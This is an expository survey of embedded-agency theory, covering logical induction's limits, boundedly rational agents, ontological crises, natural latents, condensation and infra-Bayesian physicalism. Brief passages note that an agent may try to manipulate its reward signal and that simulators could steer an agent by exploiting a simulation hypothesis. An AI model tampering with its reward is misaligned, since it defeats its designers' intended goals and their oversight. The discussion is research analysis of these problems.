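Almost all of these results concern what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices on any finite number of days are replaced with nonsense. The price of every sentence could therefore be zero for the first million days. A Bayesian's loss bound, by contrast, holds from the first observation.

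No program can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any required precision, a deadline after which the theorem's price would stay that close to one dollar. One could then decide whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its price missed any of these deadlines. If the sentence is provable, the search would find a proof. If it isn't, its price tends to a limit below one dollar, so it would eventually miss a deadline. But no program can decide which sentences are provable.

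The algorithm is a little better than the criterion, because its construction limits how much each trader can gain. The argument about the trading firm implies that trader 3, with a budget of four dollars, can gain no more than 384 dollars from the day it joins. But for trader 100, with a budget of one dollar, the same calculation gives a limit of more than 10<sup>30</sup> dollars. If only a trader that far down the list can exploit some pattern, the prices may fail to reflect the pattern for an extremely long time.

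The algorithm is also impractical. To check one set of prices, it considers every combination of truth values for the sentences on which the firm trades. Fifty unrelated sentences have more than a quadrillion combinations, and the algorithm may have to check a huge number of sets of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal". They compare their result to Solomonoff's theory, which no computer can run but which resembles practical methods that combine many predictors. They suggest testing whether a small set of fast traders, working in a limited domain with approximate prices, would learn logical patterns in practice.

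*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory also gives neither an upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do nor a usable estimate of how much computation the reasoner needs for a given task. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that it isn't easy to see how their algorithm updates its beliefs, and that there may be a more principled account of the individual steps.

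A logical inductor also can't choose which sentences to reason about. Someone interested only in Goldbach's conjecture can't direct it to relevant sentences. An agent smaller than its world badly needs this ability because it can work out only a few consequences of what it knows.

### From prices to choices

One use for a logical inductor is to predict other programs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, describes a program called FairBot that plays the prisoner's dilemma once against an opponent whose code it can read. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Two copies of FairBot cooperate. If the statement "both cooperate" were provable, each copy would find the proof it needs and cooperate, making the statement true. By Löb's theorem, whenever Peano arithmetic can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable,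 it can also prove the statement itself. But FairBot can't respond to strong evidence that falls short of a proof. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could use a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates" while it searches for a proof.

Choosing an action is harder than predicting an opponent. The obvious method is to ask how much reward to expect if one's own program outputs each available action. The program will in fact output only one of them, so for a deterministic agent every other supposition contradicts a fact that it could eventually work out. A logical inductor's conditional probability is a ratio of prices:

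$$\mathbb{P}_n(\text{reward}\mid\text{action})=\frac{\mathbb{P}_n(\text{reward and action})}{\mathbb{P}_n(\text{action})}$$

Suppose the inductor is almost certain that the agent won't take some action, and prices a share in "action" at a tenth of a cent. The action appears to have a 90 percent chance of success if a share in "reward and action" costs 0.09 cents, but only a 10 percent chance if it costs 0.01 cents. Traders have almost nothing to gain by correcting a difference of 0.08 cents, and both shares pay nothing if the agent doesn't take the action. The agent might therefore avoid a good action because of a bad estimate it never tests. Garrabrant and colleagues say they can't guarantee reasonable answers to questions about suppositions that the axioms refute.

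An agent could prevent this by taking every action at random with some small probability. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) call it unsatisfactory to require such randomness of a rational agent. They keep the idea of strategies competing for influence, but have the strategies recommend actions instead of trading in sentences.

Their agent faces a series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. In every round it chooses an option and estimates its reward. Each hypothesis also recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory never asks what an option would have paid if the agent had taken it, and uses only the rewards that the agent receives. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

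- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It has to keep testing the hypothesis by following its advice, and the hypothesis's record on those tests must fall without limit.

The record adds up the differences between what the agent received and what the hypothesis promised:

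$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t)$$

where *M* is the set of test rounds, *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward in round *t* and *h<sub>t</sub>* is the promise.

The theory gives sensible results for bets on mathematics. Suppose in each round the agent can take a known sum or a bet that pays one dollar if a distant binary digit of π is 1. If the agent can't predict the digits, it learns to almost always take the bet when the sum is below 50 cents and the sum when it is above 50 cents.

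A boundedly rational inductive agent can also handle a decision that would leave a logically omniscient agent with no stable choice. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this round, and 0 if it chooses B. A deterministic agent that knew its own choice and the value of each option would always prefer the option it didn't choose. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take A. The hypothesis "take A and expect 0.5" is correct whenever the agent tests it, so the agent can estimate less than 0.5 only finitely often. Its average reward must then be at least 0.5 in the long run. Since B pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take A in almost every round. The hypothesis "take B and expect 1" overestimates the reward by 1 each time the agent tests it.

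Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent, which holds an auction in every round. The hypothesis with the highest bid determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its current wealth, so one that keeps overestimating its rewards runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance whose total grows without limit over time, so the agent can test it again. The combined allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the overestimates it funds become negligible on average.

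This method avoids the logical inductor's exhaustive search for prices. If every hypothesis runs within a certain time limit, the agent needs only that limit multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. In most settings, no such agent can run within the same time limit as the whole class of hypotheses it considers.

The theory is less informative about games. Suppose two of these agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Each agent cares only about the current round and can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a pair of such agents can learn to approximate, as closely as desired, any pattern of play that gives each agent more than it can guarantee alone. Mutual cooperation is one such pattern, and it can last if both agents test defection in the same rounds, because each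 then finds that defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 3. Many other patterns also satisfy the theorem, and the theory doesn't determine which one the agents will reach.

These guarantees, too, hold only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion could also make the agent's beliefs coherent, as logical induction does. Because the agent considers only the current reward, it has no reason to avoid an option that gives a high reward now but makes the rewards in every later round low.

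## How can an agent use several models at different levels of detail?

A logical inductor can assign a probability to the result of a calculation it has no time to finish. Someone who wants to know whether a gas tank will burst usually takes a simpler approach and switches to a model that leaves out most of the detail.

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules. A fine model includes the position and velocity of each one, six numbers per molecule, and every collision. A coarse model uses only the pressure *P*, volume *V*, temperature *T* and amount of gas *n*. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, where *R* is a constant, relates them. It implies that heating a sealed tank from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by 10 percent.

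An agent with both models will mostly use the coarse one, so it has to recognise when that isn't good enough. Suppose a tank can withstand 200 atmospheres. The agent can rely on the gas law if it predicts 30, but should check with the finer model if it predicts 199. The law ignores the space that molecules take up, and at this density the true pressure of air is 3 or 4 percent higher than the law predicts, which is enough to burst the tank.

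The agent must also translate between the models. Going from fine to coarse is a calculation:

$$T=\frac{m\,\overline{v^2}}{3k}$$

Here *m* is the mass of a molecule, the bar denotes the average of the squared speeds, and *k* is a constant. No such formula gives the arrangement of the molecules from the temperature, because an enormous number of arrangements have the same temperature. The coarse model can supply only a probability distribution over them.

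Finally, the agent must decide what a disagreement between the models means. At 30 atmospheres the models differ by less than 1 percent, and the agent can ignore the difference. At 199 atmospheres the coarse model is wrong. Sometimes the fine model is wrong instead. If oxygen molecules moved, rotated and vibrated as classical mechanics implies, warming the gas in a sealed tank would take about 40 percent more heat than it does in measurements. Quantum mechanics corrected this error in the theory of the molecules.

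### A need without a theory

Demski and Garrabrant discuss this problem briefly. They compare the agent's models to several Bayes nets (diagrams of how quantities depend on one another) that differ in accuracy. Because its processing power is limited, the agent has to rely on the less accurate ones and switch to a better one when necessary. Contradictions between levels may be harmless, or they may mean that one of the models needs revision.

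They add that standard probabilistic reasoning doesn't account for this very well. The gas shows one reason. Bayes' law treats the two models as rivals, so a single pressure reading that the gas law excludes would reduce its probability to zero, although the agent would still want to use it the next day. (Reading the coarse model as a credal set, which leaves the molecules' behaviour open, is one way to avoid this.)

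But Demski and Garrabrant don't define a level, give a rule for switching between levels, or prove a theorem. The only formal proposal they cite is about goals.

### When a goal refers to the old model

Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a gas at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. The agent now has a better model, but it no longer knows which states of the world fulfil its goal. Peter de Blanc (2011) used this example in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* to introduce the term "ontological crisis", where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists.

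AIXI never has such a crisis because its rewards arrive as inputs, and its inputs stay the same whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

He proposed a way to carry a goal from an old model to a new one when both have a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a table *T<sup>x</sup>* gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A second table, *A*, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The method looks for a map φ that translates every new state into a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state *s* is then the average value of the old states *o* to which it translates:

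$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{o}\phi(o\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a map ψ in the other direction and requires each model to simulate the other as well as possible. An agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action would do, translate the result back, and arrive at nearly the same forecast as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the best pair of maps minimises

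$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

where *D* measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero if they are equal. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables. This version follows his explanation in words.)

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes its corridor has four cells. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps, and the best of ten runs produced the translation below. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal, standing in the second of the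 four old cells.

| New cell | Old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it would get half the value for standing in the middle cell, and it is much less clear that anyone intended this.

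De Blanc called his method ad hoc and hoped that others would find better ones. The search found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves. The method is also intractable for large models, because φ needs a column for each state. A model that records only whether each of 100 molecules is in the left or right half of a box has more than 10<sup>30</sup> states. Finally, the method assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change.

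Another weakness is that the map depends only on how states behave. Suppose an agent lives in a ring of four identical-looking rooms and its goal is to be in a particular one. Every rotation of the ring gives an equally good map, so the method can't determine which room in the new model is the goal. The method also tries to make each model simulate the other, which is impossible when the new one is much more detailed. For example, a forecast based on a single temperature can't recover where each molecule will go, so even the best map scores badly.

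Demski and Garrabrant suggest that people cope with such changes because everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, which a revolution in physics leaves intact. Quantum mechanics, for example, changed what physicists believed about air but not what counts as a warm room. They also ask what happens to values if the high-level model itself changes radically.

### Concepts that any good model must contain

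Temperature survived the change of physics because it does a job that any adequate theory of gases has to do. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state precisely when a concept is safe in this way. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observables, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. These might be the detailed molecular states of two distant portions of the same gas. Each agent explains the connection between the portions with a latent variable of its own. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

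- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, the two observables are independent, so Λ accounts for everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy:** either observable alone is enough to determine Λ.

In symbols,

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda),\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

where *H*(Λ|*X*) is the average number of bits needed to specify Λ to someone who knows *X*.

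Temperature very nearly meets both conditions in a gas that has settled down. Collisions soon erase any other connection between distant portions, and each portion gives almost the same estimate of the temperature. The typical error of an estimate from *N* molecules is about 82 percent divided by √*N*, which makes an estimate from a single molecule useless, but the error is only 2.6 percent for a thousand molecules and less than 0.003 percent for a billion.

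If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. In the exact case, this follows because Alice's latent can be calculated from either *X*<sub>1</sub> or *X*<sub>2</sub>, and the two results always agree. Given Bob's latent, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent, so the two results are too. Two independent quantities that always agree can't vary, so Bob's latent must fix the value of Alice's.

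Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use the entire state of the first portion as his latent, because once that state is known, it can't be correlated with anything. He can also use the entire state of the second. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each portion alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

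For example, suppose a toy gas is hot or cold with equal probability. Each portion of a cold gas is in state 1 or 2, and each portion of a hot gas is in state 3 or 4, at random and independently of the other portions. Alice's latent is "hot or cold", which is one bit. If Bob's latent is the state of the first portion, which is two bits, Alice's is easy to calculate from his, since states 3 and 4 mean hot, but his can't be recovered from hers. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so the two agents have the same concept under different names.

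The result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. If a latent mediates with an error of ε<sub>med</sub> bits, and either observable determines a second latent to within ε<sub>red</sub> bits, then the first latent determines the second to within ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub> bits. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to have any value. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats the experiment. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The majority in one batch usually matches the majority in the other, and predicting one from the other leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins close to fair. The theorem implies that the bias determines the majority to within 0.12 bits.

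Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be determined from either of two observables alone and that accounts for their entire connection. Suppose two portions of a gas that is still mixing can each be hot or cold, and they match 75 percent of the time. All four combinations can occur, so any quantity that can be determined with certainty from each portion alone must be a constant. A constant doesn't explain why the portions usually match, so they have no exact natural latent.

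The theorem gives some assurance that certain goals will still make sense after an agent's model changes. If the agent defines its goal by the temperature of the gas, and temperature is a natural latent, then every later model that fully explains how distant portions of the gas are related will contain the temperature in some form. If the goal is instead to keep one particular molecule in the left half of the tank, the theorem doesn't guarantee that later models will contain that molecule's position, because no other part of the gas carries information about it.

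This solves only part of the original problem. Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide the world into observables, and they must give those observables the same probabilities. The gas law and the molecular model give them different probabilities at 199 atmospheres, where the agent needs to know which one to trust. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

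### Filing information by the questions it answers

A natural latent is a single concept, but an agent with many levels of description needs a system of concepts. Sam Eisenstat proposed a theory of such systems, called "condensation", in 2025. Demski's review of the theory, *Condensation* (2025), explains it with an information desk. Each visitor arrives with one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the better.

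Ordinary data compression would put everything into the shortest possible notebook, but the clerk would then have to fetch all of it for every question. Writing a separate notebook for each question reduces how much the clerk fetches for a single question, but the clerk then fetches information common to several answers several times. The best arrangement puts shared information in its own notebook, tagged with exactly the questions that share it.

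Let *X<sub>Q</sub>* be the answers to a set of questions *Q*, and let *Y<sub>S</sub>* be the notebook tagged with the set *S*. The cost of answering *Q* is

$$\sum_{S\,\cap\,Q\,\neq\,\varnothing}H\big(Y_S\mid Y_T\text{ for all }T\supsetneq S\big)\;\ge\;H(X_Q)$$

We count only the information each notebook adds to the notebooks that have all its tags and at least one more, because the clerk always fetches those too. For example, a notebook on fluid mechanics doesn't need to repeat what is in the one on differential equations. The right side is the information in the answers themselves, and the left side can't be smaller than this under any arrangement of the notebooks. A condensation is perfect if the two sides are equal for every possible *Q*.

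The toy gas shows how the score works. The questions ask for the states of three portions of gas. The figures below are in bits and adapt an example from Kirchner's (2026) *Elementary Condensation*, with portions of gas in place of words.

| Arrangement | Portion 1 | Portions 1 and 2 | Portions 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible cost | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Full state of each portion in its own notebook | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
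| "Hot or cold" tagged with all three portions | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| "Hot or cold" tagged only with portions 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Only the third arrangement is perfect. In the last arrangement, the notebook for portion 1 has to repeat whether the gas is hot, so the clerk fetches that bit twice whenever a question also concerns portion 2 or 3.

Eisenstat proved that perfect condensations of the same answers must correspond to each other. For any set of questions *S*, the combined contents of all the notebooks whose tags include the whole of *S* in one system determine the combined contents of the matching notebooks in the other, and vice versa. Two agents may distribute information differently among the levels, but the total information from any level upwards is the same. An approximate version of the result covers nearly perfect systems.

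A system of notebooks suits models at several levels better than a single latent does. In a draughty room, one notebook might give the average temperature and be tagged for every portion of air. Another might describe the draught and be tagged only for the portions near the window. Each portion would also have its own notebook for its remaining molecular detail. A natural latent corresponds to the simplest such system, with one shared notebook and a private one for each observable.

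### What condensation leaves out

Some data have no perfect condensation. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and there are three questions: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Any two answers determine the third, so the three together contain only two bits. But any two answers are also independent, so they share no information that could go in a common notebook. With a separate notebook for each answer, answering all three questions requires reading three bits. Any arrangement that reduces this number increases the number of bits that must be read for some smaller set of questions. Demski notes that in cases like this even an approximately perfect condensation may not exist.

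Demski admires the theory but doubts it is a good model of thinking. It counts the pages the clerk fetches but not the work of deriving an answer from them, so it "still ignores the issue of bounded computational power". He also finds the system of tags artificial. A more natural clerk would read a general instruction book, work out which notebooks are relevant and fetch only those. But that change makes the best arrangement trivial, because one could compress the answer to each possible set of questions separately. Demski suggests counting storage too, so that repeating shared information would add to the total, but nobody has worked out that version of the theory.

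A second difficulty is that a perfect condensation requires every shared notebook to be recoverable from any single answer it helps to explain. Temperature can be recovered from a large portion of gas but not from one molecule, so the theory fails if each question is about one molecule. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research Directions in Condensation*, therefore relaxes the requirement. In an "almost perfect" condensation, the shared information has to be recoverable only from any sufficiently large group of the relevant answers. For temperature, answers about a thousand molecules would be enough.

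The concepts of two almost perfect condensations match one to one if the sets of questions they concern are far enough apart in size or content. Eisenstat uses a picture of a tree to show what goes wrong otherwise. One concept describes the tree's overall shape and another the shape of a branch. If the branch takes up much of the picture, a sample that misses it may contain too little information about the whole tree, and the two concepts become hard to separate. Physical systems with structure at every scale, such as a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, have this problem throughout. Physicists describe these systems with a series of increasingly coarse variables, which they can choose in several ways. Eisenstat would like a theorem relating two such choices. For a random walk, he expects each concept in one set of variables to follow from a few concepts in the other.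 He also says that his worked example, in which the hidden concepts are the biases of dice, is rather artificial, and that the theory needs better examples.

There is also no general method for finding a good condensation. The number of possible sets of tags doubles with each additional question, so an agent can't try them all. Kirchner used the score to compare existing methods for extracting concepts from the internal activity of small language models. On artificial data with seven known concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active, achieved 86 percent of the possible improvement over storing every item separately. On a task where the shared concept was a choice among 50 words, an older statistical method did better. On random passages from the web, no method improved on separate storage. Kirchner attributes this to the arbitrary choice of using positions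 in the text as the questions. These experiments test whether the score ranks methods sensibly. Kirchner did not test the theorem's main claim, that two systems with good scores will contain the same concepts.

### Does the need come from being small?

Part of this difficulty comes from the agent being smaller than its world. An agent that could run the molecular model instantly would have no reason to use the gas law, and would never have to decide when to switch between them. Condensation partly explains why a limited agent benefits from coarse concepts: an agent that wants to know whether the tank will burst can look up the pressure without reading the rest of its stored information. But neither condensation nor natural latents gives a rule for recognising that 199 atmospheres is too close to the tank's limit of 200 to rely on the gas law.

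Translating goals would be difficult for an agent of any size. De Blanc's agent had more than enough capacity to model both corridors. Suppose an agent as powerful as AIXI cared about the temperature of a gas instead of a reward signal. Its hypotheses would be all possible programs, none of which has a label on the part that represents temperature. The agent would know everything each program implied but would still need a rule for finding the temperature in it.

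An agent's size affects when the problem arises. De Blanc imagined that programmers would specify a goal in one model and have it translated into a family of others before they switched the agent on. An agent large enough to hold every hypothesis from the start would need this translation only once. An agent with room for only a few hypotheses has to invent new models as it learns, and each time it must again work out what its goal refers to.

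## How can an agent locate itself in its own model?

A program that computes the universe has no labels showing which part is temperature or which part is the agent. An agent with an exact model of the world would still have to work out which machine in the model is its own and which events are its observations. Naturalized induction is the problem of learning a model of the world that includes the learner as a physical part.

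### What AIXI's model leaves out

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI's model of its environment to a world with a slot for the agent. The agent's actions come in through the slot, and the environment's program does not compute them.

Suppose an approximation of AIXI runs on a computer inside a robot, and the robot could drop an anvil on that computer. The agent may have watched anvils crush other computers, and it may predict exactly what the broken metal will look like. But every one of its hypotheses still takes the agent's next action as input after the impact.

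A commenter on Rob Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014) objected, in a discussion of the anvil, that an agent like AIXI can represent its destruction indirectly, as an event after which it can never again gain reward. The commenter was right, because AIXI's hypotheses include a program that ignores all actions after the impact and gives no further reward. Bensinger conceded the point but replied that an agent needs to know everything useful about the physical conditions for its computations, not just when they will end. The rule that reward stops is also a separate clause in the program, unconnected to what the program implies about other computers. The agent can't learn this rule by trial and error, because the first trial destroys the agent.

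*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives an example that such a clause can't handle, the "Heating Up" game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires a very long computation. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Suppose one agent finds the way in by brute force and overheats, while another finds a shortcut and stays cool. Both perform X, but the first gets nothing and the second gets ten prizes. A program that receives only actions can't return both results, because the results depend on how each agent arrived at X.

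### An attempt to state the problem

Soares wanted to state the problem of naturalized induction as precisely as Solomonoff had stated his. That requires a set of environments, a way to score predictions and a weight for each environment, and Soares found an open question about each:

- Most computable environments don't contain the agent, so an embedded agent should face only those that do, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. The set must also include the real world, and today's physics may be wrong about what that is like.
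- Predictive loss is a poor score for an embedded agent, which can influence what it will see. One that covered its camera and predicted darkness would lose almost nothing. It is unclear whether an agent should score better for making its surroundings easier to predict, or for building new sensors.
- Simple environments should get more weight, as in the Solomonoff prior, but it is unclear how to measure the simplicity of a "possible reality" before settling what the possible realities are.

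Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already put an agent entirely inside its environment in 2012. Soares objects that their definition assumes a distribution that describes our beliefs about the environment, and that this distribution is most of what a theory of naturalized induction should provide.

He also shows why we can't shrink Solomonoff's predictor until it fits into the world. Suppose a predictor considers a million programs and lets each run for up to 1,000 steps per turn. Running them all may take a billion steps per turn, and any world that contains the predictor would need at least as many. None of the programs it considers can run enough steps to compute that world, so the predictor assigns zero probability to its own existence.

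Soares concluded that an embedded agent must reason about environments it can't compute, which would require a theory of logical uncertainty. Logical induction appeared the following year, but it leaves his three questions open. Agents that predict their own actions, such as Joint AIXI, don't answer them either, because their hypotheses describe a stream of actions and observations and need not specify which machine produces it.

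### Bridging hypotheses

Demski and Garrabrant outline a 2013 proposal by Bensinger. The agent keeps what it knows about itself by introspection separate from its hypothesis about what the universe is like, and uses a separate "bridging hypothesis" to connect the two.

Suppose the universe is a row of black and white tiles, and the agent knows by introspection that its camera has read 1, 0, 1, 0 in the last four seconds. All three of these hypotheses fit:

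| | Physical world | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| A | All tiles switch colour every second. A camera hangs above tile 1, which starts black. | A reading of 1 means black. |
| B | All tiles switch colour every second. A camera hangs above tile 2, which starts white. | A reading of 1 means white. |
| C | No tile ever changes. A camera hangs above tile 1, which is black. | A reading of 1 means black in odd seconds and white in even ones. |

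A and B both match every reading so far and predict the same next one. But if a weight is about to fall on whatever hangs above tile 2, the agent will keep seeing under A and will see nothing more under B. The agent needs to know where its camera is, and it can't determine this from its readings so far.

C has simpler physics than A but a more complicated bridge. A natural way to compare them is to extend Solomonoff's weights to both parts:

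$$\text{weight}=2^{-(\ell(\text{physics})+\ell(\text{bridge}))}$$

Suppose A needs 10 bits for the physics and 3 for the bridge, and C needs 8 and 9. A then starts out 16 times as probable as C. If the bridge's bits were not counted, C would be four times as probable as A. Worse, a universe containing only a stone would fit any readings, because the bridge could list them. If the bridge's bits were weighted too heavily, the agent would conclude that the universe consists of camera readings.

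*Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* concedes that this balance is easy to get wrong, and that a scheme that works for one kind of mind may fail when the mind moves to new hardware. It still argues that an agent probably can't do without bridge hypotheses. Without a link between its perceptions and its beliefs, the agent would collect readings but never use them. The one possible exception it names is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have seemed best before it observed anything and so never revises its hypotheses. The post's author did not understand that theory well enough to say whether it solves the problem.

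Demski and Garrabrant ask whether the three-part structure is right. They don't think babies learn this way, and add that the philosopher Thomas Nagel would call these hypotheses "views from nowhere", since each describes a world as if from outside it. This is perhaps a strange way for an agent to describe a world it lives in.

Suppose identical cameras hang above tiles 1 and 3, both tiles start black, and identical machines process the readings. A complete description of this universe covers both cameras and everything that will happen to them, but it leaves out which camera is the agent's. The bridge has to specify this, even though no physical fact determines it.

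### Looking for one's own program

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) gives the most developed answer. It replaces the bridge with a search through each possible universe for places where the agent's own program is running.

An agent that has to learn a bridge can go wrong. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera. The agent may consider the hypothesis that physics works as usual until every pixel goes black, and then some constant of nature changes. If the agent's hypotheses are about pixels, this one is only a few bits longer than ordinary physics, because "every pixel is black" is a short description. A physicist would dismiss the idea, since nothing in the laws of physics singles out that camera.

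One could reply that an agent has to learn the bridge only once. By the loss bound, a Solomonoff predictor that doesn't know a 1,000-bit bridge has at most 1,000 bits of extra loss. Kosoy and Appel answer that learning by acting can take far longer than learning to predict. An agent that must find an *n*-bit password by trying passwords one at a time may need 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts.

Kosoy gave Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, a stranger reason in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Intelligent beings in another universe might simulate the agent and record its observations in a place that is easy to describe. If this makes the bridge 100 bits shorter, the simulation hypothesis gains a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>. The agent could become convinced that it lives in the simulation, and the simulators could then steer its behaviour by controlling what it expects to happen next.

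In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about physics and computation. It covers pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a state of the physical universe and *y* assigns an output to every program. Like a credal set, it can leave some things unspecified, including the outputs of programs the agent hasn't run. It can also relate *x* to *y*, for instance by implying that the number on a certain screen is the output of a certain program.

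A construction called the bridge transform uses these ties to work out which programs the universe runs. The idea is to suppose that a program outputs 0, then suppose that it outputs 1, and compare the physical world in the two cases. If it looks the same, nothing shows that the universe runs the program. If it looks completely different, the universe certainly runs it. In between, the overlap matters. For a program with two possible outputs about which the agent knows nothing,

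$$P(\text{runs})\;\ge\;1-\sum_x\min\big(P(x\mid 0),\,P(x\mid 1)\big)$$

where *P*(*x*|0) is the probability of the physical state *x* if the program outputs 0. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1 and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The overlap is 0.2 + 0.1, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 0.7.

The test works only if the agent is uncertain about the output. An agent certain that 2 + 2 is 4 can't consider a world in which the sum is 5, so the comparison fails and the universe counts as running "2 + 2" everywhere. For this reason, Kosoy holds that ordinary Bayesian hypotheses can't be used for the test.

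The agent then applies the test to itself. Its program takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action, and the quine trick gives the agent access to the program's text. To determine whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent compares two possible outputs of its program on seeing one, for example raising the left arm and raising the right. If the physical universe differs between the two cases, the universe runs the program on the input "red room", and the hypothesis predicts a red room.

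A hypothesis needs no separate rule to locate the camera. One in which physics changes when the camera goes dark must now describe the camera and the towel in terms of particles or fields, which takes many bits. Nor does a hypothesis need a special clause for an anvil. After the anvil has crushed the computer, the hypothesis gives no reason to think the universe runs the program on any longer history.

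To choose a policy, the agent supposes that its program follows each candidate and works out the worst-case loss. Kosoy and Appel restrict this supposition to histories in which the universe also ran the program at every earlier stage. Without this restriction, the supposition would also cover copies that someone might run with false memories, and the agent could never rely on its own past to learn.

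The post establishes the basic mathematical properties of this theory for finite sets of states and programs. It doesn't yet prove that a physicalist agent learns faster than one with bridge rules, which was a large part of the motivation. A year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the open problems but no new objections.

### What such an agent can't want

An agent of this kind cares about which programs run and what they output, not about physical objects as such. This avoids ontological crises, because every hypothesis refers to the same programs, whatever its physics. If the agent wants diamonds, its goal refers to a program that simulates the physics in which its designers defined "diamond". The agent must then value a simulated diamond as much as a real one.

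The bridge transform leads to a harsher restriction, which is that the agent can be certain that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. The program might be running in details that the agent's description of the universe leaves out. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it would assume that any program it wanted not to run was running, so this preference would not affect its choices.

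Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more programs never makes things worse. Suppose an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Its loss *L*, which it wants to keep low, must satisfy

$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{red only})\ge L(\text{both}),\qquad L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{green only})\ge L(\text{both})$$

The agent may prefer seeing red to seeing green, but it can't prefer seeing neither to seeing red, however unpleasant red rooms are. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome. For any agent, the destruction of the universe is the worst outcome, and adding another universe can never do harm, even if that universe is full of misery.

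A reader asked how the theory could then describe people, who easily imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy replied "I don't know" and listed some possibilities. In the later review, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and said every known solution requires "biting a strange philosophical bullet". Kosoy still considered the theory the best guess about naturalized induction.

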